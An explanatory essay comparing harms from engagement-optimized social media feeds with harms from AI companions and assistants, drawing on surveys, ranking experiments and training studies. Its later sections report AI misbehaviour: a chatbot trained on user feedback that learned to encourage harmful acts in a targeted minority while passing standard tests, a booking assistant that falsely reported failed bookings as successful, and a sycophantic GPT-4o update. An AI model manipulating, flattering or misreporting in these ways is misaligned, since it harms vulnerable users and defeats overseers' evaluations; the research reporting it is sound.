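# How Harm from Engagement-Optimized Feeds Differs from Harm from Relational AI Agents

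## What is being compared?

Engagement-optimized feeds and relational AI agents are both consumer software that adapts to its user. A feed is the scrolling stream of posts or videos on a service such as TikTok or Instagram. A relational agent is an AI system that simulates a continuing relationship with its user, such as a friendship or romance. Researchers have argued for years over whether and how feeds harm people. Research on harm from relational agents is newer, and lawmakers, parents and scientists worried about these agents often start from what they know about feeds. Whether that is a good starting point depends on what the two have in common.

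### Two ordinary sessions

A recommender system is a program that orders a feed by predicting how a particular user will respond to each post in a pool of existing posts. The feed is engagement-optimized if the system predicts engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists the signals as clicks, follows, reactions and dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item).

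A hypothetical student opens a video app on the bus home. She swipes away the first clip, a recipe, within a second. She watches the next, a stranger's account of failing an exam, twice, and sends a third to a friend. Without her typing anything, the system has three new signals, and its next batch has more clips about exams. Other people made all of these videos before she opened the app, for anyone who might watch. The system set the order in which they appeared, and she picked among them.

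That evening she opens another app, where for two months she has been talking to a character she named Theo. The app stored the exam date last week, so a message in Theo's voice is waiting, asking how it went. She types that it went badly. In the reply, Theo has been worrying about her all day and asks which question gave her trouble. She explains and mentions that her father will be angry, and the next message is about him. Twenty minutes later she types goodnight.

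Theo is a persona, a stable character with a name and a manner. The stored exam date is memory, information about the user that the app keeps for later conversations. The app generated each of Theo's lines only after she typed hers. She also disclosed things that her swipes would not have revealed, partly in answer to questions. Li and colleagues emphasize that a feed gets its data from users' choices among visible items, while a conversational system can prompt users to disclose the information it then adapts to.

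A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a product that its maker sells as a relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates five widely used ones, also selected by how they are marketed. Their users can set a companion's appearance, gender, age and back story, and can get pictures, a synthetic voice or video calls from it. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chatbot that its maker sells for many tasks. Some people use one for company anyway, which is why *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended and whatever else the person wants from it. The term "relational agent" is equally broad because it describes a role, which a homework assistant can take on without its maker having planned it.

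Studies of what people do with these products support the broad definition. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found that people on both moved back and forth between company and practical help. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers research in which most of the children said they turned to chatbots for homework help and also when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious.

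### An objective and a form of interaction

A product can be both engagement-optimized and relational, because the first term describes what a company tunes the product to increase and the second describes a form of interaction. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose makers explicitly optimized it for engagement metrics. Evaluators in *Playing Games with My Heart* found substantial dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make) in the five companion apps they tested, along with game-like features of the kind that keep people coming back. The companies behind feeds and companions also overlap. In July 2025, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), xAI released AI companions to its Grok subscribers and to X Premium users, who are paying customers of a social network.

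Feeds and relational agents can also exist without being optimized for engagement. A feed that lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, uses no prediction of engagement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly a model sought a bond with its users but asked for conversations of five to ten minutes each weekday. The model was a relational agent, but nobody was tuning it to lengthen the sessions.

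A comparison between "feeds" and "companions" varies at least two things at once. If users of a companion app do badly, the cause could be the engagement target, the simulated relationship, or the combination of the two. A company could change either one separately, by dropping the engagement target and keeping the character, or by removing the character and continuing to optimize for return visits.

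### How many people use them

More young people still scroll feeds than turn to AI for advice or companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the study, 72% said they spent time online scrolling short-form content, mostly on TikTok and Instagram, while 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The relative difference is larger for heavy use. According to Pew figures in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 4% of teenagers use chatbots "almost constantly", compared with 21% for TikTok and 17% for YouTube.

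Estimates for adults vary so much that differences in the wording of the question must explain a good deal of the variation. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three months later, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reported that 35% had tried a companion app, though only 8% called themselves frequent users. Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), also using data from May, gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users. This figure includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including romantic chat and amusement. Only 31% of that group considered their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of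 adult internet users.

British figures need similar care. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had used an AI companion at least once, and nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. The 20.2% is probably too high for the country as a whole, because they recruited through an online research panel and 92.7% of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos study they cite. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 and asked what people used AI for, rather than whether they had used a companion product. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

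The evidence is more consistent on which products people use for this. Among the British adults who reported any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a product designed for companionship. Respondents could pick several products, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Since a third of adults reported such use, the 5% amounts to under 2% of all British adults. American figures show a similar pattern. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, although that question covered use for any purpose. Among US adults generally, the shares are 44% and 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The typical relational agent is therefore a general-purpose assistant that the same person also uses for other tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

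This is compatible with companionship making up a tiny part of assistant use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. That figure is a share of messages, while the surveys count people. Someone who confides in ChatGPT once a week and uses it for work every day hardly affects the message share but counts in full in the surveys.

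### Harm compared with what?

To call a bad outcome a harm from a feed or a companion is to say that things would have gone better otherwise. To define "otherwise", Knox and colleagues compare the actual user of an AI companion with the same user in two imagined worlds, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The companion does harm if its user, or some other person, ends up worse off overall than they would have been in either of those worlds. This is a version of the counterfactual comparative account of harm in philosophy. On this account, a claim of harm is a causal claim, so finding that companion users are lonelier than other people does not establish harm.

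The second comparison is easy to forget. Suppose a widower gets an hour of comfort from a companion app each evening, but the character pleads with him to stay whenever he tries to log off, so he sleeps badly. He may be better off than he would be without the app, but he is worse off than he would be with the same app minus the pleading, and this definition counts that as harm. A product can therefore be harmful even if the company shows that people are better off with it than without it.

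Knox and colleagues wrote the definition for companions, but it applies to feeds with little change. The alternatives are no feed and a feed that ranks by something better than predicted engagement. Different experiments address each type of comparison. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, which approximates not having the product. Kirk and colleagues tested design by giving people one of five variants of a single model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A null result in one kind of study is weak evidence about the other comparison.

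The definition excludes a mere failure to benefit someone, but when the comparison is with a better-designed product, it is not always clear whether a product does damage or just provides less good than it could. People will also disagree about what counts as "more responsibly designed." Comparing with a world without the product requires guessing what the user would do instead. In the Gallup study that Gault describes, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and for some of them the realistic alternative to a companion is a feed.

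### Bonds with something that answers

A parasocial bond is one-way, as when a viewer feels close to a presenter or an influencer who doesn't know the viewer exists. People form many such bonds through feeds, along with ordinary two-way ones, since they also message friends and answer comments there. Neither kind of bond is with the recommender system. The student on the bus may feel something for the stranger who failed an exam, but she probably feels nothing for the program that put him on her screen.

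Many writers also use "parasocial" for AI. Kirk and colleagues apply it to relationships between people and AI models, and *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* uses it in its title. The word fits awkwardly because what users type changes the reply they get, and television audiences never had that influence. If "parasocial" means only that the other side feels nothing, it may suit agents well enough, and teenagers at least seem to see them that way. In a survey of 13- to 18-year-olds described in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56% believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. In the poll of adults by the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center, 36% of the people it classed as companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent wrote that it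 does not care, though it is "good at making me feel like it does."

Knox and colleagues take no position on what, if anything, the relationship provides to the AI, and require only that the system appear supportive and caring to the human. That seems the right scope for a comparison of harms to people. It reserves "parasocial" for bonds with influencers who cannot answer each viewer, and treats a bond with something that does answer as a separate case. Researchers have to measure the effects of that bond rather than simply infer them from studies of celebrity fans.

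### Who thinks the comparison holds

In *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (Brookings, 2025), the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein argues that the United States is about to repeat with AI companions the mistake it made with screens and social media. The country makes companies test medicines for years before sale, she says, but has let information technology through with very little oversight, and children's health has suffered as a result. In her view, companions also run on an engagement model, which uses flattery and declarations of love. She would treat them as a public health threat, with tools that include keeping minors off them altogether.

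The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) also presents relational AI agents as an extension of the business behind engagement-optimized feeds. The Center, a longtime critic of social media, argues that the attention economy turned people's focus into a commodity, and that an attachment economy is now doing the same to the capacity for human connection and bonding, which the Center regards as more fundamental.

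*AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, by the criminologist Sameer Hinduja (2026), is based on a distinction between talking to other people and talking to an AI. Social media connects people to one another, so the danger parents have learned to fear is another person, but a general-purpose assistant involves no other person. Hinduja therefore thinks rules written for social media fit these assistants badly. Hinduja makes an exception of companion and role-play apps, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship, and thinks they need their own regulatory category and safeguards, though not the broad definition in the GUARD Act, a bill before the US Senate. Hinduja also thinks social platforms are drifting "toward parasocial consumption", which makes the social media category less useful even for them.

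Li and colleagues, computer scientists at Arizona State University, make a more limited comparison. They note that both technologies run a loop in which the service observes behavior, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents, and gets a new response. They suspect that generated replies and stored memory make the loop tighter in conversation than on a feed, but they call this a hypothesis about design, not a measured difference in effects. In their view, research on social media indicates what to look for in people who use conversational AI over months, but it cannot replace studying those people. They also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful, since it can help someone learn or feel supported.

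## How does an engagement-optimized feed cause harm?

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A program has to choose which posts each user sees. Its choices can waste people's time, worsen their mood or turn them against each other, even if the company doesn't intend any of this.

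### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking starts with a pool. After removing clearly illegal material, the system assembles a set of candidate posts for one user. On X these come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search of everyone else's posts, according to documentation for the ranking code from xAI, whose Grok technology the feed uses. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, count ten such actions in Twitter's system as of April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

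score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The system shows the user the highest-scoring posts, with advertisements in between. It logs what the user does with them, and those logs become training data for the next round of predictions.

Changing the weights alone can change which post ranks first. Suppose post A, a photo of a friend's puppy, has a 0.10 chance of getting a like from a particular user and a 0.01 chance of getting a reply. Post B, a rant about cyclists, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. With equal weights, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so B ranks first. The order flips once a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes.

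Real weights can be more lopsided than that. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that the formula also heavily weighted predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", which lets users reduce some of the content they don't want. It also warned that platforms change their weights frequently. X released a newer version of its code in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

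Companies rank by engagement partly because they sell advertising and need people to stay. They also need a measure that a program can use to choose which of 500 posts to show someone right now. Predicted clicks work for this, while a goal like "keep users entertained" is too vague.

Users have some influence over this process, though often less than they would like. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used researcher-controlled TikTok accounts to test both deliberate signals and implicit ones, such as watching a video for longer. Both kinds changed how much personalized content appeared. Getting rid of a topic was harder, because the most effective control, marking a video "Not Interested", is in an unintuitive place in the interface. The student on the bus would have to find that control to take back the signal she gave by watching the exam clip twice.

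### Why longer sessions can leave people worse off

People can stay longer on a feed without liking it more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can mistake longer use for greater enjoyment. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest silently hopes that someone will take the bowl away.

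Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self, "system 1", goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self, "system 2", compares the session with other things the person could be doing, but it can decide whether to leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows about the impulsive self's weakness. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

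Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call its "moreishness".

If the person opens the app at all, the expected session length and the expected net benefit are:

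length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term of each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self values. The second covers the scrolling that continues after the reflective self wants to stop, when each item provides no value and reduces the benefit by *W*. Extra moreishness therefore makes the session longer and less beneficial.

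Take *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and let the company make its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The company sees sessions grow from five items to seven and concludes that the feed is improving. But at *p* = 3/4, a session would run to eight items and leave the user worse off than not starting, so her reflective self doesn't start, and she deletes the app. The company could also have reached seven items by keeping *p* at zero and finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The user's net benefit would then be 3.5 instead of 0.5, but a company that looks only at session length can't tell the two cases apart.

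This theory doesn't measure how much of any real feed is moreish content with little value. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that some moreish content is also valuable, and more of that content can help people up to a point. A critic could also ask why the reflective self should decide what is good for a person, since people sometimes enjoy things they later regret.

Experimental evidence indicates that the conflict is real, however. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), paid people for a limited time to cut their social media use, and the reduction persisted after the payments ended, which suggests that the use was habitual. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which suggests that some were scrolling more than they wanted. Using a model fitted to these results, the paper attributes 31% of social media use to self-control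 problems. The percentage depends on the model's assumptions, but the demand for limits does not. The harm here is the loss of the sleep, homework or conversation that the extra scrolling replaced, and it can occur even if nobody sees anything upsetting.

### What ranking does to political content

A feed could also cause harm through the content it shows people. Much of the experimental research on this is about politics, partly because elections gave researchers a reason to investigate.

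Milli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of users' choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they had 806 users install a browser extension that saved the top ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings vary) more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility between political camps. They also made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents.

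Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. At least for politics, the feed seems to show people tweets they engage with but don't want. Asking people what they want is not an obvious fix, though. Re-sorting the tweets by what each user said they wanted reduced the anger. It also made the tweets less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other side and fewer attacked the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

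Epstein and colleagues suggest how a feed could drift away from its users' wishes. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a weak negative correlation with theirs, at −0.15. People's likes and reposts fit their values well. Their replies fit much less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that clashed with their values. Because the ranking gives replies heavy weight, someone who replies to a post to rebuke its author could be shown more posts like it. The data on individual behavior are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say that the proposed loop still needs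 a causal test.

Both studies examine what the ranking shows, and Milli's also examines how people react to individual tweets. Neither tests whether a ranked feed has longer-term effects on people's attitudes, and the best-known results on that question are null. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on those outcomes.

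Those results are serious, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to interpret them narrowly. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Some participants had already chosen the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could test switching the ranking on as well as off. Switching it off had no measurable effect on political views, as at Meta, but switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction.

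The asymmetry is probably related to whom people follow. Users who got the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their timelines after a return to chronological order. If so, removing the ranking from long-time users is a poor way to measure how it first affected them. Such an experiment compares them with people who have just left a ranked feed, when the relevant comparison may be with people who never had one. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, however, that only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and that these people may react differently. A shift in opinion is also not a harm in itself, and people who object to this one presumably do so because nobody asked for it.

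Neither switch affected affective polarization, which means dislike of the other party's supporters. Experiments that target hostile posts directly have changed it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people as they scrolled. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention. After a week with such posts pushed far down the feed, people rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, pushing more of them up the feed made ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the first is compatible with anything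 from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees), but it is reassuring that they are similar in size and opposite in direction.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which ran simultaneously on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one inserted news from credible outlets. Averaged over all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. This is a very small change in how any one person feels, but it equals roughly two and a half years of growth in affective polarization in the United States, which has been rising by about 0.6 points a year.

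Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Piccardi's team found no significant change in engagement. A claim of harm needs a more responsibly designed feed as its comparison, and such a feed is a realistic product if a company can reduce hostility while losing little or no user attention. It may not be more pleasant, though. Stray's participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or posts that defy political stereotypes.

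All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they can't show what would happen if writers adapted to a new ranking, and they may underestimate its effect. Stray's team also couldn't reach people's phones, where most scrolling happens. Simulation is one way to study a change to everyone's feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed for every user at once and finds 1.5 fewer retweets per user on average, with attention spread more evenly across accounts. But engagement went up in a third of the runs, and simulating retweets can't show how users would feel.

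### Well-being and social comparison

The largest experiments on how feeds affect mood asked people to leave the platform altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) had some users deactivate one of the two services for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while control groups did so only for the first week. A combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

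The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out in a critical article. But the control group also spent a week off Instagram, so the comparison understates the effect if a single week has lasting benefits.

Changing the feed has improved well-being less than leaving the platform has. Gauthier's team found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's ranking on or off, and Stray's team found none after six months of reordered posts. Piccardi's participants reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while scrolling a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference was gone in the survey after the experiment. The order of posts may therefore account for only part of what bothers people about social media, though this is a guess because the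 studies covered different platforms in different years.

Social comparison may also contribute to the harm. A user who sees post after post about other people's holidays and exam results may feel that her own life falls short. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times in the mid-2000s. Students' mental health got worse after it arrived, and the evidence on mechanisms pointed to unfavorable comparisons with peers. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so for most of that period students had to visit each other's profiles to make these comparisons. The harm therefore doesn't seem to require engagement ranking, though ranking could make it worse by selecting the most admired photos.

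Allcott's team found in exploratory analysis that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, which would fit with social comparison. But their experiment didn't test that explanation, and for Facebook the people who benefited were over 35. Subgroup results like these can easily arise by chance, so they need replication.

Public concern focuses on adolescents, but the reranking experiments enrolled only adults. What we know about adolescents suggests that averages can mislead. Li and colleagues cite research in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. These are correlations, and a teenager may scroll more because she already feels bad. Still, a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If one user in ten lost 0.6 SD of well-being and the rest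 lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.06 SD, the same size as the Facebook effect. That average could also come from almost everyone losing a tiny amount, and we can't tell from the average alone which happened.

### Harm that passes through other people

Feeds also affect what people write. Research that Li and colleagues summarize found that users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later, and that users adapted to the norms of their networks. These findings are about what people post, and people may not feel any angrier than before.

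Divisive posts seem to get more engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that this predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. In Piccardi's data, however, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Where divisive posts do get more engagement, politicians and influencers can notice and write more of them, and then even readers with chronological feeds will see them. Milli and colleagues make this point about their own baseline, because its "neutral" tweets came from users of a platform that had ranked posts by engagement for years.

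People also stay on a feed because others are on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth asked college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on the platform, they wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have everyone at their college, themselves included, deactivate. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, so the first amounts don't simply measure what the products are worth to her, as an economist would normally assume. She stays, which makes it a little harder for the next student to leave.

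This complicates the comparison with a world without the product, since a person could be the only one of her friends without TikTok, or none of them could have it. Deactivation experiments like Allcott's study the first situation. The people who left Facebook for six weeks still had friends on it, and they may have gained less than if everyone had left together.

In all of this, the software is a go-between that selects from what people have already made. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) distinguishes social media, which mediates between a user and a human conversation partner, from a chatbot, which is itself the partner. A feed can put the rant about cyclists above the puppy, but a person wrote the rant, and other people's replies taught its author to write another. The peers whose photos make a student feel inadequate are real, and so are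 the friends she would miss if she quit. Lost time comes closest to being a harm from the software alone, but even then she is usually scrolling through things other people made.

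## How does a relational agent work, and is it also optimized for engagement?

A company that runs a relational agent, unlike one that runs a feed, can change the words its users read. Some companies have tuned those words to increase engagement and published the results. An agent can encourage attachment even when its maker has set no engagement target, because people tend to give high ratings to replies that please them.

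### How a companion app produces a reply

Theo's lines come from a language model, a program that generates text one small piece (a "token") at a time by predicting what comes next. The model has no fixed character, so the app gives it one by sending it a document before every reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people can create and share on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The document contains the company's general instructions, the character's description and the conversation so far. Replies in these apps averaged roughly 50 to 65 tokens, or a few sentences.

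When the student types that her exam went badly, the model might receive an instruction to keep replies short, a description of Theo as an attentive friend, that evening's messages, and a stored note that she had an exam today. Another program searched the app's records about her for relevant information and added the note to the model's input. Theo can seem to know the student better every week even though the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training, stay the same. Li and colleagues stress that adapting to the current conversation, retrieving stored information and changing the weights are different processes, and their argument doesn't assume that the weights change.

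The same process could have produced the message waiting for her that evening, started by a timer or a stored date instead of something she typed. In a voice call, software can turn her speech into text and read the reply aloud, though some newer models handle audio directly. Meta's model can also add a picture the user didn't ask for.

Keeping a persona stable takes training as well as instructions. Meta had people mildly challenge its characters to test whether they stayed in role. The share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in an early version to 5.8% six versions later.

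### Training on ratings of single replies

Before release, companies usually train a language model on people's ratings. In a common method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The company then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies.

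This procedure doesn't measure how long anyone stays. But a rater who judges one exchange can't see what a month of similar exchanges would do to someone, and may prefer the reply that feels nicest now. Li and colleagues cite research finding that training on preferences can favor answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

Training on users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up, is cheaper than paying raters and possibly riskier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them. When only 2% of users responded this way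 and the rest rewarded sensible advice, the model learned to identify the 2% from background details about them and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem in that 2% condition. Adding safety examples had little effect on the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but it backfired with a booking assistant. Instead of learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk people out of booking.

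Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore can't establish how many real people would give such feedback, or whether any commercial product has learned to exploit them. It does show that a product could learn to do so without the company intending it, and that good average ratings wouldn't rule this out.

A milder problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. In a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. In small tests before release, users had seemed to like the update.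 Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

### Training for longer conversations and return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually frank account of training for engagement itself. It describes work on Chai, an app with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model that is very weak by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then labeled replies in the app's chat logs by what users did next. In the basic version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking, and they trained a small reward model to predict this. The chatbot then generated four candidate replies at each turn, and the app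 showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

This made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers also compared three ways of labeling the replies over thirty days, using separate groups of new users. "Retention" here is the share of users still active on day 30, and all figures are relative to the same chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
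|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have remained, a 30% improvement means that 13 did. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Aiming only for longer conversations produced the longest ones but raised retention least. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict roughly this if some of the extra conversation was "moreish", holding users without giving them much. But retention rose in every group, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was better off.

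Meta has since done something similar on a far larger scale. Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how much of the test week people were active, and depth is roughly how much people used the characters if they used them at all. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They also used predictions of users' behavior, including whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, to help select examples for further training.

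Meta released eight new versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Letting the model add pictures unasked contributed to a 2.1% gain in breadth. Version 12 was the one failure, because Meta had optimized it too heavily for the reward model's scores. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, but depth fell by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis.

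Engagement can rise without manipulation. Over the project, the share of users' prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from over 20% to under 5%, and people will talk more to a chatbot that answers them. Meta's tests can't separate use that people would endorse from use they would regret, for the same reason that session length can't on a feed.

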